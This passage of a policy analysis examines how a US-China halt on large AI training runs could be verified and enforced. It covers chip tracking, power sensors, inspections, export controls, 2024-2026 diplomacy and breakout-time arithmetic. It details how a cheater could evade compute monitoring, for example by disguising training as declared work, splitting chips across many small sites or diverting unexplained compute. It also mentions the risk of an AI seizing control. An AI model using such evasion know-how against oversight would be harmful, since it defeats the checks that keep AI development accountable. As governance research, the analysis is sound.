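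Network taps avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices. They record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, which inspectors compare with what the declared work should produce. This could expose false declarations and undeclared work in known data centres. Simple taps could be fitted to existing equipment, but capturing all the data would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device to capture a cluster's traffic, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

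A third layer relies on sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing a data centre has done, then subtract the work its owner declared. If too much is left over, the owner may be hiding a training run. Inspectors check the declarations by repeating random pieces of the declared work on a separate cluster that both countries trust. Somebody would have to build those clusters, install the sensors and find ways to detect fabricated records. Even then, the estimates would have a margin of error.

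The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees report violations privately to inspectors, perhaps at regular in-person meetings. These programmes could start soon, and a large project has many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a government could assign a secret project to a small, closely watched group of loyal staff, and the group could be even smaller if AI did most of the engineering.

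Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Interviews need almost no new equipment, but nobody knows how well they would work against people who had rehearsed their answers. More reliable lie detectors would help, though Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies provide the last layer, using spies, intercepted messages and hacking. They already do this work and do not need the other country's permission. Their evidence is harder to share, since publishing it may expose a source, and smaller countries would have to trust Washington or Beijing. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

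Several imperfect layers of verification can work well together. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. In practice their failures would overlap. For example, a small team of loyal engineers would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that depend on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but think a determined country could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

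### How long would preparation take?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of research. The quickest may be a secure processor attached to each AI chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

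Security built into the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues think two to five years is a reasonable estimate for developing a version that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government. Fitting it to existing chips might take another one to two years, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were. If AGI could arrive within three years, a halt would have to begin with inspectors on site and move to automatic monitoring later.

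The two groups also disagree about how useful rough measurements are. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but have an outside connection fast enough for text and too slow for a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the chips but not to see anyone's code. Baker and colleagues think methods that only distinguish training from use are too coarse to complete any of their four checks. But they are considering a wide range of possible rules, and for a halt, inspectors mainly need to know whether the chips are training.

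*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, relies on much the same tools as the RAND plan. Both plans use inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chips, and cryptographic proof of training, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals. Only the Oxford plan adds approval before training starts. Prior approval would simplify enforcement, because inspectors who found an unapproved run could order it to stop without first working out what it was for.

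In 2026, researchers began testing some of these methods in the laboratory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. But this was under cooperative conditions, and nobody had systematically tested the software against people who disguised their work. If its error rate were the same for training and other workloads, it would also wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 workloads that weren't training.

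Researchers have since begun studying how to detect training disguised as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declarations against the electric current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, using recordings in which training is hidden inside declared customer service. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also tries to identify a chip's work from physical signals. These are the right experiments, but a treaty would need detectors that still work against a government that could obtain copies, practise against them for months and use whichever disguise worked best.

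### What a hidden cluster could do

The draft treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 total arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10^23 operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models well short of the frontier.

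The largest cluster that could stay undeclared is 16 H100s. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its rated speed. The time that a hidden cluster needs is therefore:

time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

The last column of the table shows a run 100 times larger than the ban allows. In 2023 an American executive order required companies to report training runs above that size.

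| Hidden H100s | Cost of chips | Needs approval (10^22) | Banned (10^24) | 100 times the ban (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, such as two years for 16 chips to reach the ban's threshold, because they assume lower-precision arithmetic, which runs about 2.5 times as fast. The comparison between clusters is the same under either assumption.

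A single group of 16 chips poses little risk. It could run small experiments but would need five years to break the main limit once. A cluster of 100,000 chips is dangerous within a month but hard to hide, since the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. Satellites can see the power lines, the cooling equipment and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be very difficult to find.

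The hidden clusters that matter most therefore contain between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. A cluster of 10,000 could exceed the main limit in three days and finish the larger run in about nine and a half months, while a cluster of 1,000 would need a month to exceed the limit and eight years to finish the larger run. The low limit gives inspectors time because a cheater would commit a clear violation long before catching up with the frontier.

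Small errors in monitoring large, declared data centres could be just as dangerous. If sensors and records left 5% of the computing in a 100,000-chip data centre unexplained, its owner could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips and break the limit in six days. A country with a million declared chips that could coordinate the unexplained 5% would have 50,000 chips and could finish the larger run in two months. Reducing the unexplained share from 5% to 1% would do far more good than finding every 16-chip cluster in the country.

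The RAND methods also aim to detect larger training runs than the smallest ones the draft treaty would ban. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft's limit. Negotiators who relied on those methods might have to raise the limit or accept that some violations would go unnoticed.

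A country willing to break the agreement openly would not need secrecy. With 100,000 declared chips, it could expel the inspectors in the morning, exceed the limit that evening and finish the larger run in a month. Scher and colleagues considered closing the chip factories and destroying existing chips, which might lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more, but chose to keep the chips because of their many other uses. Monitoring therefore has to be continuous, since inspectors who visited four times a year might arrive two months after the run had finished.

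### Inspections that a country could refuse

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to locate its large clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues hope to have clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the smallest covered clusters under monitoring might take two years.

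If one country suspected a hidden site in another, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country.

But the order would need the Executive Council's consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it. A refusal under the AI treaty would still raise suspicion, and the agreement could count it as a violation. But a government might also refuse in order to protect a legitimate military secret, and the other side could not tell whether it was hiding that or banned training.

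### How much can a country afford to show?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough for each country to see whether the other is complying, but not so much that either learns how to defeat the other. Often no level of openness satisfies both conditions. They found that this problem had obstructed arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

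AI inspections could expose a country's data centres to attack and its models to theft. Baker and colleagues worry less about attack, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But the draft treaty would also gather chips into fewer places, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage because the chips would be easier to disable. Chinese generals might worry that this would make it easier for the United States to target them.

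The danger of theft has a more promising answer, which is for both countries to guard a cluster that takes in a company's code and data and releases only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Secrets are easier to protect when verifying a halt, because chip counts, power readings and limits on connections reveal much less than tests of a model do. Inspectors who wanted the most certainty would still need access to sensitive code, because they would have to check declarations by repeating parts of the work.

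In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that a technology is harder to control when inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from civilian ones, and when it is deeply embedded in armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors have to look closely to distinguish similar uses, and if the technology is also widespread, they have to do so in many places that contain unrelated secrets. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

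AI seems to fit that description, although one argument for a halt is that a superintelligence project would need so many chips that it would be easy to tell from civilian AI. The number of chips would distinguish it from a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's fraud detection, but not from the next commercial chatbot, which a company would train in the same data centre with the same staff and much the same methods. The company itself might not know in advance how capable the model would be.

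The draft treaty treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Inspectors then have to measure only size, but the rule also bans much useful commercial work. Allowing exceptions would require inspectors to judge purpose again. If a company could exceed the limit to train a medical system, inspectors would need to see far more of the data and code to determine whether it was really a medical system.

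### Better algorithms and fewer chips

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as engineers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, a little slower than Amodei's guess of a factor of four. At the threefold rate, 1,000 hidden chips that would need eight years today to match a training run of 10^26 operations could do so in three and a half months after three more years of progress. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary home computers.

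Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computing about sevenfold, equal to almost two years of normal progress. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

Limits on research would be the hardest part of a halt to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But a few people with ordinary computers and a good idea might leave almost no trace. Many researchers would also object to this surveillance, even if they supported limits on large training runs.

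### Many sites, longer answers and secret projects

Developers are learning to train one model in several data centres at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so a search for one enormous building could miss it. A cheat could also divide 1,000 chips among 63 sites, with no more than 16 at each. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector who found one site would not immediately know about the other 62.

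Dispersal also creates problems for the cheat. More sites require more technicians and deliveries, which means more people who might talk, and slow connections between sites delay training. The best defence is to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. If inspectors can account for nearly every chip, it matters less where somebody might hide the rest.

Tracking chips does not prevent existing models from becoming more useful without further training. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer, and users can run thousands of copies together. The draft mostly doesn't restrict this because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up the development of its successors, a halt would also have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research.

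AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work, and they could screen for AI research too. But a government running its own copy of a model would remove the screen. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside closely guarded data centres and monitoring everything it does there. It would be too late to do this for powerful models that anyone can already download. Delaying a halt therefore makes it harder to verify, because each new generation of models adds to what inspectors have to watch after training stops.

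A halt would be hardest to verify at military and intelligence agencies, which have large data centres, loyal staff and good reasons to keep foreigners out. The draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated measurements, which are the least developed methods. Washington and Beijing might each insist on this exception for themselves and distrust the other's use of it. But a secret project would still need chips. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had made or received, and had found all but 2,000 of them, they would know that no hidden project there could use more than 2,000.

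### Counting chips made in China

This calculation is feasible for most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia designs the majority, TSMC makes around nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Two or three companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip.

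China's own chips are the main exception, because no American or neutral inspector counts them. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of each other's former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Chips would be harder to monitor this way, because a missile needs a truck but enough processors to matter could fit in a car. Inspectors would need to watch the production lines as well as the gates, and compare the number of finished chips with supplies of silicon and memory.

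Chinese chip factories are large and few, which would make them easier to inspect. Beijing could open them to inspectors in return for access to American and Taiwanese factories, which it would need anyway to check American compliance. Chips that the Chinese factories made before inspections began would be harder to verify, because production records might be incomplete or false. American agencies would have to decide how many unaccounted-for chips they could tolerate.

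### Does denial make chips easier to count?

Chip controls can help by keeping AI computing in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart point out that this reduces the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement needs. Controls on chipmaking tools also limit how many chips Chinese factories can make, and therefore how many chips only Beijing can count.

But chip controls also encourage smuggling, and smugglers avoid leaving records. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The estimate is very uncertain, but even 100,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a month if someone could gather them together. A country with that many unrecorded chips might be unable to prove that it had no secret project, even if it had none.

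Verifying a halt depends on how many chips inspectors cannot find, and that number can rise even as the total falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could buy freely and had a million chips with full sales records. If inspectors failed to find 1% of them, 10,000 would be missing. Suppose instead that denial reduced China's total to 600,000, half of them recorded and half smuggled or made at home. If inspectors missed 1% of the recorded chips and 20% of the others, 63,000 would be missing. With 300,000 recorded chips, denial would make a halt easier to verify only if there were fewer than 35,000 unrecorded ones.

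The November 2026 rule on renting may have a similar effect. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay outside China, where their owner can meter their use and American officials can ask to see the records. If the rule pushes the company towards smuggled or Chinese chips, the company will have less computing power, but inspectors will find it harder to learn how that power is used.

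Some forms of denial would avoid much of this damage. Washington could allow sales or rentals if the buyer reported where the chips were and accepted monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could replace blanket bans while meeting the same security aims. The Chip Security Act's requirement that exported chips be trackable would probably do more for a future halt than a longer list of chips that China cannot buy.

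Dropping the controls altogether would not restore a full count of China's chips. China would probably keep building its own industry because it has seen how easily Washington could cut off supplies, and the smuggled chips would still be unaccounted for. Those chips will matter less as they wear out over the next few years, provided smugglers do not replace them, but Chinese production is likely to grow. A government that wants to keep a halt possible can therefore justify controls on chipmaking tools more easily than controls on chips, because tool controls limit the supply that outsiders cannot count, while chip controls push buyers towards it.

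## Would Washington and Beijing make a bargain and keep it?

Inspections are useful only if both governments agree to them and then act on what the inspectors find. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, but they have not agreed to slow AI development.

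### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023, at a meeting near San Francisco, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved official talks on the dangers of AI. Delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said Chinese officials suspect that any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap.

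Biden and Xi did better in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because either country could comply while still using AI to track missiles, pick targets and advise the person making the decision. They set up no way to verify compliance. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

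The administration changed its mind because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public in spring 2026 for fear that hackers would exploit it. That alarmed officials in both capitals. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they particularly wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals doesn't require either country to slow its own work on AI.

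On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week Xi had visited Washington, and both governments had announced an incident channel and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The two announcements, printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Officials had evidently negotiated a text, though it committed them to little.

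Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even with such rules, a warning could come late. OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials were contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

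### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China's official account of the meeting mentions no such exchange. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the account from Xinhua, the state news agency. It records one new agreement, to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship. On AI, it reports what each leader wanted but no commitments. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump listed AI with energy and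 farm products as areas for more cooperation.

Bessent said on American television the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human, a much narrower rule. Neither version appears in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

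None of these accounts contains a promise to slow AI development, limit training or admit inspectors. At a news conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins" and indicated that restrictions on advanced chips would stay, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

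Military contacts have made more progress. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. Officers from the two countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

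### Have chip controls prevented cooperation?

If denial made cooperation impossible, agreements should have come when the United States loosened the controls and stopped when it tightened them. The record only partly fits:

| Meeting | Chip controls at the time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tightened seven months before | None |
| Peru, November 2024 | The same, with more to come in December | Humans to decide on nuclear weapons |
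| Beijing, May 2026 | Loosened in January to allow H200 sales | A dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | H200 sales still allowed | An incident channel, not yet working |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days before | An unwritten understanding on military AI |

The Geneva talks are the best evidence that chip controls hinder cooperation. But the Chinese delegates also did not take loss of control seriously, which gave them another reason to change the subject. Six months later, with the controls still in force, Xi accepted the statement on nuclear weapons. The looser chip rules of 2026 may have helped the May and September meetings, but Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face also gave both governments new reasons to talk.

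Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington announced its rule on renting chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, three days before the suspension was due to expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, because the Communist Party will choose its leaders in 2027.

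Beijing is willing to break off talks, and has so far done so more often over Taiwan than over chips. It cut several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

Cooperation on AI survived the November rule partly because negotiators had kept chips out of the talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended this in May, saying that separate meetings on chip exports might create a better atmosphere. It works for an incident channel because officials can report a runaway AI agent without discussing how many chips anyone has. It would not work for a pause, because the two governments would have to count each other's chips, limit their use and decide whether China could buy more. Shenzhen is therefore evidence that limited cooperation can survive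 chip denial, but it is not enough to show that a pause could.

The Geneva talks do not rule out a pause either. The Americans had no offer to make on chips, so the Chinese complaints led to nothing. In a negotiation over a pause, Washington would learn from the same complaints what Beijing wanted in return.

### What Chinese officials and researchers want

China's government approves of controlling AI but objects to most American plans for doing it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering". Just before Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, replied that AI should benefit everyone and that China opposed exclusive groupings.

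Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. This accurately describes Amodei's plan and much American policy. A Chinese official who agreed with Cui could cooperate on accidents but still reject a pause on the grounds that it would freeze the American lead.

Beijing takes the same position on nuclear weapons. It refuses to join talks with the United States and Russia on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller. At their summit in Shenzhen, the three presidents declared that nobody could win a nuclear war but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China could make the same argument about AI as long as it has fewer chips and weaker models.

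Chinese officials have paid more attention to loss of control than the Geneva talks suggested. In September 2024, four months after those talks, a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. One of the risks it listed was that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Listing a risk is easy for a government, but it gives Chinese negotiators an official text to cite if they want to discuss the subject further.

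Some prominent Chinese scientists would go much further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. In March 2024 both had joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose "red lines", including one that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who also expects superintelligence, wants to build it.

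Others doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that large language models lack real understanding and prefers systems that learn from little data. Such sceptics might readily accept a ban on superintelligence because they do not expect anyone to build it soon, but they would be less willing to accept foreign inspectors to enforce the ban.

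American experts disagree about what the Chinese leadership believes. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks Beijing sees several AI races and cares most about spreading AI through its economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

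If Remler is right, Beijing has more to gain from a halt than its public statements suggest, because it wants to win the AI race but expects to lose. If Kennedy is right, China would lose little from a halt, but its leaders would see little need for one. Either way, Beijing would have reason to ask for chips in return for agreeing.

### What American officials would accept

In Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it. He called the technology almost completely good but said people had to watch its bad elements. A treaty with international inspectors would be the kind of regulation he rejected. A bargain between two presidents might suit him better, since he prefers personal diplomacy and has said that guardrails are good.

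Bessent gave a different reason for continuing. He said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. More evidence that AI is hard to control would not ease this concern, because he is worried about Chinese models that do what their users want. An agreement would have to cover the models China already has, or at least leave the United States free to defend itself against them.

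Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US–China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

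McGuire's limit could change, however. In May Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre at Kennedy's think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. By the end of September the two governments had announced a dialogue. Within a few months, one alarming model and several accidents had shifted what was politically possible, although they produced only talks and an unfinished alert system.

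The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which could change American policy again. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But leading Democrats attacked the sale of H200 chips to China, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the Shenzhen summit with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". The new Congress may be more eager to regulate American companies and less willing to let a president offer Beijing anything.

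### How much warning would a breach give?

Suppose the two governments agreed to halt anyway. Their safety would depend on breakout time, which is how long a country abandoning the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. Breakout time has to be long enough for the other side to notice, decide on a response and carry it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train, and that the United States has a million chips as fast as the H100 while China has 200,000. At the speed per chip used earlier for hidden clusters, training would take the United States 29 days and China 145 days.

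If China cheated with all its chips, it would finish training on day 145. The United States would need only 29 days, so it could start much later and still finish first. If it took 30 days to notice and 30 more to decide, it would finish on day 89, nearly two months before China. China would finish first only if the Americans took more than 116 days to start. If the United States cheated, it would finish on day 29. China could not finish before day 145, even if it noticed on the first day and started at once.

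The country with more chips therefore gains more from cheating. It is also likely to have better models to build on, which would shorten its breakout time further. Chip denial reduces the number of chips in China, which makes a Chinese promise safer for the United States to accept but an American promise more dangerous for China to accept. Beijing would probably ask for much stronger guarantees or more chips in return.

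China's advantage is secrecy. An American project would have to stay hidden from journalists, members of Congress, rival companies and its own employees, while the Chinese government controls the press and can silence most critics. If the United States took four months to notice a Chinese project, China could win the race in the example. Washington should therefore worry most about noticing a Chinese project too late, while Beijing should worry most about an American breakout too fast to answer even with immediate warning.

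The two countries could reduce both worries by sealing most of their chips under joint guard and leaving 100,000 in use in each country. Either would then need 289 days to train the dangerous system. If one cheated and the other took 60 days to respond, the other could not catch up with the same number of chips and would finish 60 days later. But it would still have 229 days to make the cheater stop.

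Better algorithms would shorten that time. If training methods improved threefold a year despite the halt, then after three years the 289-day run would take only 11 days, and a 60-day response would come far too late. To keep the original margin, each country would have to cut the chips in use to about 3,700, too few to serve the customers of even one large AI company. A long halt would therefore need either effective limits on research, which inspectors would struggle to enforce, or much deeper cuts in computing than most proposals call for.

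### Answering a breach without force

The government that discovers a violation should first find out who committed it. A company might have exceeded the limit without telling its government, or an engineer might have mislabelled a training run. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 so that officials could raise questions about arms-control compliance in private. If the other government shuts the project down and lets inspectors confirm it, the agreement may be stronger afterwards.

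If it refuses, the victim can withdraw benefits. China's suspension of its minerals ban has an end date, so Beijing could have punished Washington in November by letting the suspension lapse, without announcing any new restriction. An agreement could likewise approve chip deliveries and mineral exports for 90 days at a time, and renew them if inspectors reported no serious violation. A government that wanted to overlook a breach would then have to defend that decision in public.

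The accused country must not be able to veto the penalty, but China or the United States could do so under the MIRI draft treaty. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem. If another party complained, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no friendly country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. But China and the United States are much stronger than Iran, and either could seriously harm countries that punished it.

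The victim could also resume training, but only up to the level the cheater had reached, and offer to stop again once inspectors returned. This would deny the cheater a lasting lead. But it would bring both countries closer to the system they had agreed not to build, and each might see the other's limited response as the start of a race.

Trade penalties could deter a government early in an AI project, when success was uncertain and the penalties would hurt for months before the project produced anything. They would not stop a government that believed it was a few weeks from a decisive advantage. An agreement that relies on trade penalties therefore needs a long breakout time (the time between breaking the agreement and gaining that advantage).

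### Treaties that governments broke or left

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people in what looked like civilian laboratories and drug factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the military site, but nobody outside the Soviet Union understood the size of the programme until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

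The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The case shows that a major power may cheat on a huge scale for nearly twenty years if nobody can inspect its buildings, and that even an accident may not expose it. AI training should be easier to find than germs because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. But data centres, like drug factories, have ordinary uses, so a government could hide forbidden work in them.

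The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991, and the inspections described earlier continued until 2001. The treaty worked well while inspectors were present, though Moscow also had political reasons to comply in those years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. Washington spent five years trying to persuade Russia to comply before withdrawing in 2019. Under an AI agreement, it might have only five weeks to resolve a suspected violation.

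American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the same kind. A halt limited to the United States and China would face the same pressure if a third country began to catch up.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. American pressure worked without force because a half-built radar gave Moscow little military benefit and left plenty of time to argue.

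The United States ended the treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice it required. He wanted to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, and did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia responded mildly at first, and the two countries signed a new agreement on nuclear weapons the next year. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

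A right to withdraw would be more dangerous in an agreement on AI. In the example with a million American chips and 200,000 Chinese ones, suppose the United States gave six months' notice and both countries resumed training the day the halt ended. The United States would finish 116 days before China without breaking any rule. Beijing would need a longer notice period, or a guarantee that each country's sealed chips would return to use gradually and at an equal rate.

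### Whose promise is less reliable?

Americans have good reasons to doubt Chinese promises. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing Beijing of breaking the agreement. In a trade deal signed in 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years but bought none of the extra, partly because of the pandemic. The Los Angeles Times suggested that talks on AI could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions. Washington now believes that the terms of China's entry into the World Trade Organization put American companies at a disadvantage.

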